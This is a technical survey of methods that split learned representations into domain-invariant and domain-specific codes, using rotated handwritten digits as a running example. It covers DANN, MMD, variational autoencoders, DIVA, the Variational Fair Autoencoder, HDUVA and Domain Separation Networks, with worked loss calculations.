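# Separating domain-invariant from domain-specific factors in learned representations: variational models, training losses and evidence of transfer

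## Domain shift and the idea of splitting a representation

Domain shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A network trained on scans from one hospital may do worse on scans from another because the scanners or the patients differ. One family of methods addresses this by splitting the network's representation of its input into two parts. The shared part should have the same meaning in every domain, and the domain-specific part should capture whatever is particular to each one.

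The running example here is five copies of a set of images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, one upright and the others rotated by 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Each copy is a *domain*, a source of data with its own distribution. *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a domain as data sampled from a joint distribution over inputs and labels. In the example, x is an image, y is its class label (the digit it shows) and d is its domain label (its angle).

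In this example the images change with d, but the rule that connects image to digit does not. This is covariate shift, in which p(x) differs between domains but p(y|x) stays the same. Rotating a domain by 180° changes p(y|x) as well, because a 6 then looks like a 9 and the same image needs a different label. A change in p(y|x) is called concept shift. Yoon and colleagues give the example of two clinics that scan brains, where different scanners cause covariate shift and different diagnostic criteria cause concept shift.

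### Adaptation and generalization

Suppose a model will be tested on digits rotated by 75°. In *domain adaptation*, it is trained on labelled images from the source angles and on images from 75°, usually without labels. In *domain generalization*, it is trained on images from several source angles, and no 75° images are available before the test.

With unlabelled 75° images, a researcher can measure how far the target is from the sources and train the network to reduce that distance. Without them, the researcher can only measure distances among the training angles, and has to assume that a representation that does not distinguish 15° from 45° images will also work at 75°.

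### Plain training

In a neural classifier, an *encoder* turns the input into a vector of numbers, the *representation*, whose entries are the features. A label predictor then predicts y from that vector. Some of the models below add a *decoder*, which turns a representation back into an image.

*Plain training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training domains and minimises the average prediction error. This average does not depend on d, so the encoder may learn a detector for vertical strokes, which picks out an upright 1 very well but a 1 at 75° hardly at all. Pooling still helps, because a feature that works at all five angles lowers the average error more than a feature that works at only one. Plain training is therefore a serious baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat.

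### Making the domains look alike

*Invariant-feature methods* keep a single representation and add a penalty when it differs between domains. The best-known one is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, derive it from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, the bound is

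$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \hat d_{\mathcal H} + \beta .$$

Here $R_T$ and $R_S$ are the error rates of a classifier h on the target and source domains. The quantity $\hat d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well classifiers of the same family can tell the two domains apart. If a classifier trained to guess the domain has error ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the guesses are no better than chance and 2 when they are perfect. The last term, β, is large when no single classifier does well on both domains. Measuring β requires target labels, which are unavailable in this setting.

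DANN attacks the middle term. A second classifier reads the representation and predicts d, and the network trains on

$$E = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_y^i \;-\; \lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_d^i + \frac1{n'}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+n'} L_d^i\right),$$

where $L_y$ is the label loss on the n source images, $L_d$ is the domain classifier's loss on those images and on the n′ target images, and λ sets the balance. The encoder and label predictor minimise E. The domain classifier maximises it, which amounts to lowering its own loss.

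Training an encoder and a domain classifier with opposed goals would normally require a special procedure. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) used ordinary gradient descent instead, by placing a *gradient reversal layer* between the two. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, so the same signal that improves the domain classifier pushes the encoder towards features on which that classifier fails.

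Ganin and colleagues show the effect on a toy problem similar to the rotated digits. The source data are two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, and the target data are 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents rotated by 35°. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes accurately but misclassified some of the target points. With the reversed gradient, the same architecture classified both samples perfectly, and the target points were spread evenly among the source points in the hidden layer. The problem is easy, however, because the classes are equally common in both domains and the rotation is the only difference, so the two sets of features can coincide with their classes intact.

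The other usual method needs no second classifier. It relies on a *kernel*, a function k(a, b) that scores the similarity of two feature vectors. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width σ sets. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares similarity within each domain to similarity across them. For source features $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and target features $t_1,\dots,t_m$, the usual estimate is

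$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,s_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(t_i,t_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,t_j).$$

As Zhang (2021) explains in *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, the kernel implicitly maps every feature vector into a much larger space, and MMD is the distance between the two domains' averages in that space. The training loss is the label loss plus a weighted MMD term.

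For example, suppose the features are single numbers, 0 and 1 for two upright digits and 2 and 3 for two rotated ones, with σ = 1. The average similarity is 0.80 within each domain and 0.22 across domains, so the estimate is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22, or about 1.16. If the encoder had also mapped the rotated digits to 0 and 1, the estimate would be zero.

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, a property that *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) states for all "characteristic" kernels. In practice, the estimate depends heavily on the kernel width σ. With σ = 100, the four numbers above give an estimate near 0.0004, although the domains do not overlap. With σ = 0.01 the estimate is 1, and it would still be 1 if the gap were a hundred times larger, so the loss gives the encoder no useful gradient.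 A common rule sets σ to the median distance between samples. *Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) instead combines 19 Gaussian kernels with width parameters from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶.

### The variational autoencoder

Neither DANN nor MMD requires the representation to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, and a good invariant encoder discards the angle. Models that split the representation usually keep the angle, and many do so inside a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which joins an encoder and a decoder through a probability model.

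Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assume that each image is generated in two random steps. The model first draws a hidden vector z, the *code*, from a fixed distribution p(z), the *prior*. It then draws the image x from p(x|z), which the decoder computes. The prior is typically a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate.

Training also requires inferring which codes could have produced a given image. The exact distribution over these codes, the posterior p(z|x), involves an integral over all possible codes that is intractable when the decoder is a neural network, so the encoder supplies an *approximate posterior* q(z|x) instead. For each image, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the code. During training, the model samples a code as μ + σε, where ε is random noise, so that gradients can flow back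 through μ and σ.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each sample's probability under the first and its probability under the second. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

A VAE maximises the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

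$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when codes sampled for an image lead the decoder to assign that image a high probability. The KL term penalizes moving the code's distribution away from the prior. In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) show that the ELBO equals log p(x), the "evidence", minus the KL divergence between the approximate and the exact posterior. Because this divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. The gap closes as the encoder's approximation improves.

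For normal distributions, the penalty per coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero penalty and carries no information. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for one image has a penalty of about 3.8, so it improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than that.

This arithmetic makes a split plausible in a VAE. If the *shared code* carries no trace of the angle, the decoder cannot redraw a 7 at 30° from that code alone. Adding a second code that holds the angle, the *domain code*, then improves reconstruction by more than the KL penalty it adds. The label predictor uses only the shared code, while the decoder uses both. The domain code may well be wrong for a digit at 75°, but the prediction does not depend on it. DIVA, a VAE with separate codes for class, domain and everything else, uses this design.

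### Shared and private components before 2016

The split is much older than deep learning. *Multi-view Learning as a Nonparametric Nonlinear Inter-Battery Factor Analysis* (2016) traces it to a method that Tucker published in 1958 for two groups of variables measured on the same cases. In modern notation, which *A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (2017) gives, the model is

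$$x^{(1)} = W_{10}z_0 + W_{11}z_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad x^{(2)} = W_{20}z_0 + W_{22}z_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The factor $z_0$ affects both groups, while $z_1$ and $z_2$ each affect only one. Without the private factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, a model has to explain variation in one group with factors that also affect the other, where that variation is irrelevant.

*Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2009) is an early example of splitting a representation for domain adaptation. Given K domains, it makes K + 1 versions of every input feature, with one general version that is active in all domains and one specific to each domain. A part-of-speech tagger for financial news and computer hardware reviews can then use the general version for "the" and the specific versions for "monitor", which is usually a noun in the reviews and often a verb elsewhere.

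The argument that shaped the later neural models came from research on *multi-view learning*, in which two sensors or data types record the same scene. Its standard tool, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), looks for the directions in the two views that correlate most strongly. *Factorized Orthogonal Latent Spaces* (Salzmann, Ek and colleagues, 2010) showed that CCA can pick up noise along with the shared signal. The experiment generated 100 points in two views from one shared sine wave and one wave private to each view, projected each view into 20 dimensions, and added the same faint noise wave to both. CCA recovered the shared wave, but also the common noise and another spurious signal. The paper's model, which penalised overlap between the shared and private spaces and favoured few dimensions, closely recovered the true signals.

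On real data the gains were less even. When Salzmann and colleagues estimated 3D body pose from images, a simple nearest-neighbour search on the image features beat their models for walking. In *Factorized Latent Spaces with Structured Sparsity*, Jia, Salzmann and Darrell later reported a mean squared error on jogging of 1.461 for the 2010 model, 1.420 for plain linear regression and 0.954 for their own way of splitting. The early benefit of splitting a representation therefore depended heavily on how it was split. *Manifold Relevance Determination* also criticizes the 2010 penalties as "motivated out of necessity rather than principle".

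Bousmalis and colleagues brought the idea to deep domain adaptation in 2016. They argued that features chosen only because both domains share them can be contaminated by noise that correlates with the shared content, and they cited an experiment by Salzmann and colleagues as the demonstration. That experiment supports their argument only in part. CCA kept the noise because it was correlated within pairs of recordings of the same instant, whereas DANN and MMD do not use pairs. When Jia and colleagues repeated the test, their model discarded the noise instead of storing it in private dimensions. It ended with one shared and two private dimensions, all of them true signals. Their model's preference for few dimensions may have helped as much as the split.

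The more general worry also applies here: a loss that rewards only similarity cannot reject a nuisance that looks similar in every training domain. It is less clear whether a domain code helps, since a nuisance common to all domains is not specific to any of them. A better argument for the split is that the encoder can store the angle in the domain code, keeping it out of the shared code without losing details of the digit.

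That claim is about accuracy on new data, so the test is whether a label predictor that reads only the shared code makes fewer errors at 75° than predictors trained with DANN, with MMD, or with plain training on the pooled angles. Even a clear improvement would not show that the split caused it, because a split model also adds a decoder, a reconstruction loss and more parameters, any of which might help by itself.

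## A variational model with separate class, domain and residual codes

The Domain Invariant Variational Autoencoder (DIVA) is a VAE whose code has three parts. Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues (2019) designed it for domain generalization. On the rotated digits, the *class code* z_y should hold the digit's identity, the *domain code* z_d its angle, and the *residual code* z_x the remaining variation, such as stroke thickness. Only the class code feeds the label predictor, so it serves as the shared code and should carry no information about the angle.

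### How the model generates an image

DIVA takes the digit y and the angle d as given. It draws a domain code from a distribution that depends on d, a class code from a distribution that depends on y, and a residual code from a distribution that depends on neither. The decoder then turns the three codes into an image:

$$p(x, z_d, z_x, z_y \mid d, y) = p(x \mid z_d, z_x, z_y)\; p(z_d \mid d)\; p(z_x)\; p(z_y \mid y).$$

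DIVA keeps the fixed prior of an ordinary VAE only for z_x. For z_d, a small network takes the domain label and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, so five training angles give five priors. Another network does the same for z_y using the class label, which gives ten priors for the ten digits. Both networks train with the rest of the model, so these *conditional priors* can change during training.

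The decoder receives neither d nor y. Anything it needs to know about the angle has to reach it through the codes.

### Three encoders

DIVA infers each code from the image alone, using three encoders, q(z_d|x), q(z_x|x) and q(z_y|x), that share no layers. If they shared their early layers, the training signal that makes z_d predictive of the angle would also shape the features used to compute z_y.

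Separate encoders also treat the three codes as independent given the image, which is an approximation. A leaning 1 could be an upright 1 in the 15° domain or a slanted 1 in the 0° domain. So z_x should record no slant if z_d indicates 15°, and a slant if z_d indicates 0°, but separate encoders cannot represent this dependence. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2025) raises this mismatch as one of its objections to DIVA.

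### The objective

For a labelled image, DIVA maximises the ELBO of this model plus the scores of two classifiers. One classifier predicts the domain from z_d and the other predicts the class from z_y:

$$\mathcal{F}(d,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z_d,z_x,z_y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_d - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_x - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_y + \alpha_d\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(d \mid z_d)\big] + \alpha_y\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid z_y)\big].$$

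The expectations run over codes that the encoders sample for the image. The three KL terms compare each encoder's output with the matching prior.

| Term | Weight on the rotated digits | What raises the objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction, log p(x given all three codes) | 1 | The decoder redraws the image accurately |
| KL_d, from q(z_d given x) to p(z_d given d) | β, final value 1 | The domain code lies close to the prior for the image's angle |
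| KL_x, from q(z_x given x) to p(z_x) | β, final value 1 | The residual code holds little information |
| KL_y, from q(z_y given x) to p(z_y given y) | β, final value 1 | The class code lies close to the prior for the image's digit |
| Domain classifier, log q(d given z_d) | 2000 | The angle is easy to read from the domain code |
| Class classifier, log q(y given z_y) | 3500 | The digit is easy to read from the class code |

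### What a conditional prior does

The effect of the KL terms is easiest to see with two angles and a domain code of one number. Suppose that training has so far placed the prior for upright digits at N(2, 1) and the prior for digits at 45° at N(−2, 1), where N(μ, v) is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. For an upright 7, the domain encoder outputs a distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 0.25. The KL divergence from N(m, s²) to N(μ, 1) is

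$$\tfrac12\big[(m-\mu)^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big].$$

The variance contributes ½(0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.32, whatever the prior's mean. The distance between the means adds 0.02 against N(2, 1), for a total of 0.34; 7.22 against N(−2, 1), for a total of 7.54; and 1.62 against the fixed prior N(0, 1), for a total of 1.94.

If the encoder did not use the angle, the best it could do would be to output N(0, 1) for every image, which has a KL divergence of 2.00 from either prior. It can reduce this to 0.34 only by placing upright digits near 2 and tilted ones near −2. Since d is not one of its inputs, it has to infer the angle from the pixels, and each wrong inference gives a divergence of about 7.5. The conditional prior therefore pushes the encoder to put information about the domain in z_d.

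Encoding the same information in z_x would add a penalty of 1.94. If the encoder has to pass the angle to the decoder, using the domain code instead therefore lowers the penalty by 1.60 per image.

This reduction exists only while the two priors differ, and the ELBO alone does not guarantee that they will. Training also updates the priors, so it could move both to N(0, 1) and make the domain encoder output N(0, 1) for every image. KL_d would then be zero, and z_d would carry no information. The domain classifier prevents this. With five equally common angles, a code that contains no information about the angle leaves the classifier with an average loss of at least ln 5, or 1.61. Multiplied by the weight of 2000, this adds about 3,200 to the training loss, far more than reducing any KL term in the example could remove.

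### What runs at test time

To classify a new image, DIVA runs the class encoder and passes the mean of its output distribution to the class classifier. It does not use the other two encoders, the decoder or the priors.

The network that makes the predictions is therefore an ordinary classifier, no larger than one trained in the usual way with the same class encoder. The rest of DIVA can affect predictions only by changing the class encoder's weights during training, when gradients from the reconstruction term and KL_y are added to the gradient from the class loss. The domain encoder acts less directly. If the decoder can already get the angle from z_d, the reconstruction term pushes the class encoder less strongly to encode it in z_y.

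Ilse and colleagues treat the ELBO as "a regularizer" for the classifier, meaning an extra training term that restricts which solutions the classifier can settle on. This description fits the way the loss terms are weighted. The reconstruction term is a sum over the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, so it would total 784 if each pixel contributed about 1, whereas a classifier that guesses among ten digits has a loss of only 2.3. Without a large weight on the classification loss, the labels would have little effect on training. A weight of 3500 raises the initial classification loss to about 8,000, so learning to classify dominates at first. Once the classifier gives the right digit a probability of 0.999, its weighted loss is about 3.5, and the ELBO terms then have a substantial influence on the class code.

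The right weights depend on the data. For images of malaria cells, Ilse and colleagues raised the two classifier weights to 100,000 and 75,000. Marr Lab's *Model DIVA*, the documentation for a software library that includes the method, gives example commands for coloured digits with a class weight of 700,000 to 1,000,000 and a domain weight of 100,000.

DIVA's accuracy on new domains can change sharply with the weights on its two classifier losses. In *M-HOF-Opt*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained DIVA on the photographs, art paintings and cartoons in the PACS image set and tested it on the fourth style, sketches. They tried combinations of 1, 1,001 and 100,001 for the two weights and found that accuracy on the sketches was highly sensitive to the choice. Their grid is very coarse, and the result supports their own method, which adjusts the weights automatically during training. But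 someone tuning DIVA for an unseen domain has no images from it to tune on. Held-out images from the training domains may not help much, because Sun and colleagues point out that accuracy on them tends to reach its ceiling early and stay there.

The weight β needs less tuning. Ilse and colleagues raise it gradually from 0 to 1 over the first 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. At the start the decoder is poor, so an informative code barely improves the reconstruction, and a full KL penalty would push every code onto its prior before the decoder had learned to use it. With β at 0.1, the penalty of 1.94 in the example falls to 0.19. However, this warm-up also lets the class encoder store the angle in z_y with almost no penalty while β is small.

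### Learning from unlabelled images

Many images have a known source but no class label. DIVA can train on these as well, because the domain terms, the residual term and the reconstruction term do not involve y. Only the two terms that concern z_y need a replacement. With β at its final value of 1, the replacement for KL_y is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_y|x)}\left[\sum_{y} q(y \mid z_y)\left(\log\frac{p(z_y \mid y)}{q(z_y \mid x)} + \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y \mid z_y)}\right)\right].$$

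The class classifier fills in, or *imputes*, the missing label by assigning a probability to each digit, and the sum weights each digit's contribution by that probability. The sum takes little compute because the decoder does not take y as an input, so one reconstruction serves for all ten digits. The last ratio compares the classifier's probabilities with p(y), the frequency of each digit, and penalizes confident predictions.

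The numbers from the previous example can illustrate this if they now describe a class code. Suppose that the prior for 7 is N(2, 1), the prior for 1 is N(−2, 1), and the class encoder outputs mean 1.8 and variance 0.25 for an unlabelled 7. Suppose also that the classifier gives 7 a probability of 0.8 and 1 a probability of 0.2 for every code sampled from this distribution. The average distance to the priors is 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 7.54 = 1.78. The penalty for departing from equal probabilities for the ten digits adds 1.80, for a total of 3.58. If the classifier were certain that the image shows a 7, the two terms would be 0.34 and 2.30, for a total of 2.64. Because this total is lower, training on the unlabelled image pushes the classifier towards certainty.

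The same mechanism can reinforce a mistake. If the encoder placed this 7 near −2, certainty that it is a 1 would also give a loss of only 2.64. The unlabelled images therefore help most when training on the labelled ones has already placed most of the codes near the right prior.

Ilse and colleagues multiply the weight on the class loss by (M + N)/N, where N is the number of labelled images and M the number of unlabelled ones. If one image in ten has a label, the weight rises from 3500 to 35,000. Without this correction, adding unlabelled images would make the class loss a smaller share of the total loss.

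Unlabelled images can also come from the target domain, as in domain adaptation. Unlabelled digits rotated by 75° would then form a sixth domain with its own prior for z_d.

### No term removes the domain from the class code

Three terms of the objective act on z_y: the reconstruction term, KL_y and the class classifier. None of them includes the domain label d, and Ilse and colleagues say they do "not explicitly regularize" z_y with it. Unlike DANN and MMD, DIVA relies on the angle incurring a smaller penalty when it is encoded outside z_y.

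The strength of that incentive depends on the weights. Suppose that the class encoder also records which of two equally common angles an image has, by shifting one coordinate of z_y to 1.8 or −1.8, again with variance 0.25. Against a fixed prior N(0, 1), the KL penalty for this coordinate would be 1.94 per image. However, the class priors are learned, and each can widen to a variance of 3.49 to cover both positions, which lowers the penalty to 1.32. The penalty stays above zero because each digit has only one normal distribution to cover both angles.

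If z_d already held the angle, that leak would not improve the reconstruction, so training on the ELBO alone would remove it. However, the class loss can outweigh the ELBO. With a weight of 3500 on the class loss, the benefit of the leak outweighs its penalty of 1.32 once it lowers that loss by about 0.0004, for instance by raising the probability of the right digit from 0.9990 to 0.9994. A reduction of that size is quite possible, since a stroke that leans by 45° is normal in one training domain and unusual in another, and a classifier that has access to the angle can take this into account.

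The class code could also carry information about the angle if digits and angles were correlated. If most of the 7s in the training data were tilted, a class code that encoded only the digit would still help predict the angle.

### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

DIVA's closest ancestor, the Variational Fair Autoencoder, or VFAE (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015), does have a term that acts against leakage. Christos Louizos and Max Welling worked on both models. The VFAE is meant to learn representations that hide a chosen attribute, which could be a sensitive one, such as a person's sex in a credit decision, or a domain, written d here.

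In its simplest form, the VFAE has one code z with a fixed prior, and it supplies the domain label directly to both encoder and decoder. Its ELBO is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,d)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, d)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, d)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Since the decoder already receives the angle, storing it in z raises the KL penalty without improving the reconstruction. The label d serves the same purpose as z_d in DIVA, without adding to the KL penalty.

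Louizos and colleagues noted that, when class and domain are correlated, removing the domain in this simple form can also remove information about the class. They therefore added a second layer, in which the class label y and a further code z₂ generate the invariant code z₁, and a classifier that predicts y from z₁. As in DIVA, this classifier fills in missing labels.

Conversely, domain information can leak back into z₁ through the class. The fixed prior makes z and d independent, but the codes that the encoder produces may still depend on d. The full VFAE therefore subtracts an MMD penalty on z₁ from its objective.

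Experiments with and without the MMD penalty show that independent priors alone did not remove the attribute to be hidden, which was age in a test on records of about 147,000 patients. Without the penalty, both a linear classifier and a random forest, which is more flexible, could detect age in the model's codes. With it, only the random forest did better than chance. DIVA relies on its priors and has no such penalty, so it is vulnerable to the same kind of leakage.

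The VFAE also did well at domain adaptation. Louizos and colleagues tested it on classifying Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as positive or negative, training on labelled reviews of one product type and unlabelled reviews of another. The VFAE was more accurate than DANN on 9 of the 12 pairs, with the largest gain from books to electronics (79.2% against 73.3%), and was less than one point behind on the other three. The DANN figures come from the paper by Ganin and colleagues, not from a rerun under the same conditions, so small differences mean little.

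Classifiers trained to detect the domain, here the product type, from the VFAE's codes scored between 53% and 60%, where chance is 50%. However, Louizos and colleagues note that removing the domain completely did not guarantee better label predictions on these data.

The gain was clearer in a test on photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions. Accuracy at recognising the person rose from 78% on the raw images to about 85%, while a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting the lighting direction fell from 96% to 57%. Because 57% is still well above the 20% expected from random guessing, much domain information remained even with the MMD penalty.

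The VFAE cannot be used unmodified for domain generalization, because its encoder needs d as an input. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) points out that the model assumes this variable is always given. That is not a problem when the domains are product types, but an encoder trained on digits at five other angles has no valid value of d for a digit at 75°. DIVA avoids the problem by inferring the domain code from the image and keeping the domain out of the class encoder's inputs. It also drops the MMD penalty, although one could be added to z_y.

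### When domain labels are missing

DIVA needs domain labels only during training, but these are often missing or too coarse. *Hierarchical Variational Auto-Encoding for Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Sun and Buettner, 2021) gives the example of machines within factories within countries, where a factory label hides differences between machines. One domain can also change gradually into another as equipment wears out. DIVA represents each domain as a separate category, so it treats any two domains as equally different.

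HDUVA replaces the domain label with a hidden vector s of three positive numbers that add up to 1. This vector, called a *topic*, gives the proportions of a mixture, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one image. The prior for s is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over such vectors, with settings that make every mixture equally likely. The prior for the domain code becomes p(z_d|s) instead of p(z_d|d), and an additional encoder infers s from the image. The ELBO gains a KL term for s, and the domain classifier is removed because there are no domain labels to train it on.

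Without that classifier, little in the objective distinguishes the domain code from the residual code, since both hold variation that the digit does not explain and they differ only in the form of their priors. Nothing ensures that the topics match what a person would call a domain. Sun and Buettner also offer two ways to use rough domain information when it is available. One averages the inferred topics over a batch of images from the same source. The other uses MMD to require that the domain codes of different sources stay at least a certain distance apart, whereas the VFAE uses MMD to bring the codes of different sources closer together.

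They compared HDUVA with DIVA on images of coloured digits on coloured backgrounds. Each of the three domains contained two colour schemes, which DIVA's labels did not distinguish. When each domain was held out in turn, HDUVA's average accuracies over ten runs were 93%, 69% and 55%, against 88%, 56% and 50% for DIVA, though DIVA's results varied by 5 to 19 points between runs.

To find out why, Sun and Buettner took an image, kept its domain code, set its residual code to zero, and drew new class codes for the digits 0 to 9. A model that separated the factors should draw ten different digits in the original colours. DIVA mostly produced blurs, and when it did draw digits, it changed the colours. They concluded that DIVA stored domain information in the class code.

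The objective allows colour information to leak into z_y, but this test cannot show that it did. Setting z_x to zero also erases any colour information that DIVA had put in the residual code, which would spoil the colours in the same way without affecting any predictions. Training a classifier to predict the colours from z_y would show whether z_y contains colour information.

HDUVA's residual code seems to have little effect on accuracy. In two further experiments with gradually changing colours, removing it lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

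More surprisingly, Ilse and colleagues report in the notes accompanying their software that DIVA works even without the domain code z_d, and that the resulting model is less interpretable but easier to optimise. In DIVA's objective, the domain label d appears only in the prior for z_d and in the domain classifier, so removing z_d removes every use of d. What remains is a VAE with a class code and a residual code, trained on the pooled domains. If that model is as accurate on new domains as the full one, DIVA's advantage over plain training comes from the reconstruction loss and the class priors, and the domain code only makes the model easier to interpret.

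## The losses that keep the two parts separate and informative

DIVA relies on its priors and loss weights to keep the angle out of the class code, but neither guarantees this. Other models add a *separation loss*, a training term that discourages two codes from carrying the same information.

A split can fail through *leakage*, where the shared code contains domain information or the domain code contains class information. If the shared code still records a 45° tilt, the label predictor can come to depend on tilts that never occur in a domain rotated by 75°. A split can also fail because a code is *uninformative*, meaning that it carries no information about the input and the decoder ignores it.

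The fixes for these failures conflict. A code that equals zero for every image leaks nothing, so it trivially minimizes a loss that only penalizes leakage. A reconstruction loss rules out that code, but it also favors codes that store anything that helps the decoder, including the angle. Most methods therefore combine both kinds of term. In the formulas below, z is the shared code and w is the domain code, even where the original papers use other letters.

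### Domain Separation Networks

Bousmalis and colleagues designed Domain Separation Networks for domain adaptation from one labelled source domain to one unlabelled target domain. The model has no priors and no KL terms. One encoder computes z for both domains, and each domain has its own private encoder for w. A single decoder redraws the image from the sum z + w, while the label predictor reads only z. The loss has four terms:

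$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{recon}} + \beta L_{\text{diff}} + \gamma L_{\text{sim}} .$$

The task loss is the label loss on the source images. The similarity loss makes the shared codes of the two domains look alike, using either DANN's reversed gradient or MMD. The reconstruction and difference losses split the representation into its two parts. Bousmalis and colleagues set the loss weights α between 0.01 and 0.15, β between 0.05 and 0.075, and γ between 0.25 and 0.3. They added the extra terms only after 10,000 training steps, so that the classifier could first learn without them. They chose the weights using a small set of labelled target images, which most real adaptation problems lack.

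The reconstruction loss for an image of k pixels, with error $e_i$ at pixel i, is

$$L_{\text{recon}} = \frac1k\sum_i e_i^2 - \frac1{k^2}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2 .$$

The reconstruction loss in "Domain Separation Networks" is the mean squared error minus the square of the mean error. Bousmalis and colleagues call it scale-invariant and say that an ordinary squared error penalizes reconstructions that are correct up to a scaling factor. But the loss ignores a constant shift in brightness, which amounts to a rescaling only if the pixel values are logarithms. For an image with pixel values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a reconstruction of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 has zero loss because every error is −0.1. Doubling every pixel gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and a loss of about 0.027.

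Neither the shared nor the private code therefore has to store overall brightness. If two cameras differed only by a constant shift in brightness, the private codes could stay empty without increasing the reconstruction loss.

The difference loss is

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \big\|Z_s^{\top}W_s\big\|_F^2 + \big\|Z_t^{\top}W_t\big\|_F^2 .$$

Each row of $Z_s$ is the shared code of one source image, and the same row of $W_s$ is its private code. The subscript t marks the target images. Each entry of the matrix product is the sum, over images, of one shared coordinate times one private coordinate. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries, so the loss is zero when every shared coordinate is orthogonal to every private one.

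Suppose a batch has three images and each code is a single number. If the shared and private values are both (−1, 0, 1), the products add up to 2 and the loss is 4. If the private values are instead (1, 0, 1), the products are −1, 0 and 1, which add up to 0, so the loss is 0. But each private value is the square of the shared value, so the shared code determines the private code exactly.

Two codes are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. Orthogonality is a much weaker condition for codes that average zero, because it rules out only linear relationships. For other codes, the orthogonality loss can penalize independence. With shared values (1, 1, 2, 2) and private values (1, 2, 1, 2), every combination occurs equally often, so the codes are independent, but the products add up to 9 and the loss is 81. Subtracting each code's average first would bring the loss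 to zero, but the formula does not include this step. Scale also affects the loss, so multiplying every private code by 0.1 divides the loss by 100 without changing the information the codes contain about the image.

The difference loss also does not use the domain label, because it compares codes only within each domain. Suppose one shared coordinate is 1 for every source image and 0 for every target image, so that it fully reveals the domain. If the private codes average zero in each domain, this coordinate adds nothing to the difference loss, and only the similarity loss acts against it.

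The difference loss is also zero when the private code w is all zeros, which is why the model needs the reconstruction loss. The similarity loss pushes domain details out of z, but the decoder needs those details to redraw the image, so w has to supply them. However, the private encoder could also store the whole image in w, including the digit, as long as the coordinates of w stay orthogonal to those of z.

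Bousmalis and colleagues checked the split by decoding each code alone. In one pair of domains, the source was plain handwritten digits and the target was the same digits blended into photographs. Decoding only the shared code of a target image removed the background and left something close to a plain digit. The pictures were less clear for their other pairs, where the target was not a direct transformation of the source.

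### What a failing domain classifier shows

*Mutual information* measures dependence of any form, not only straight-line relationships. Between the domain label and the shared code it is

$$I(d;z) = H(d) - H(d\mid z),$$

where the entropy H(d) is the uncertainty about the domain before reading the code, and H(d|z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is zero only if d and z are independent. In the example with squared values, the mutual information between the two codes is 0.64 in natural-log units, which is the entire entropy of the private code, although the difference loss is zero.

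Calculating I(d;z) requires the true probabilities p(d|z), which are unknown for codes that a neural network produces. Methods therefore train a domain classifier g(d|z) and use its average log loss. That loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(d\mid z)\big] = H(d\mid z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(d\mid z)\,\|\,g(d\mid z)\big)\big].$$

The KL term is never negative, so the classifier's loss is never below H(d|z). Subtracting the loss from H(d) therefore gives a lower bound on the leakage, I(d;z), and the bound is exact only if the classifier has learned the true probabilities.

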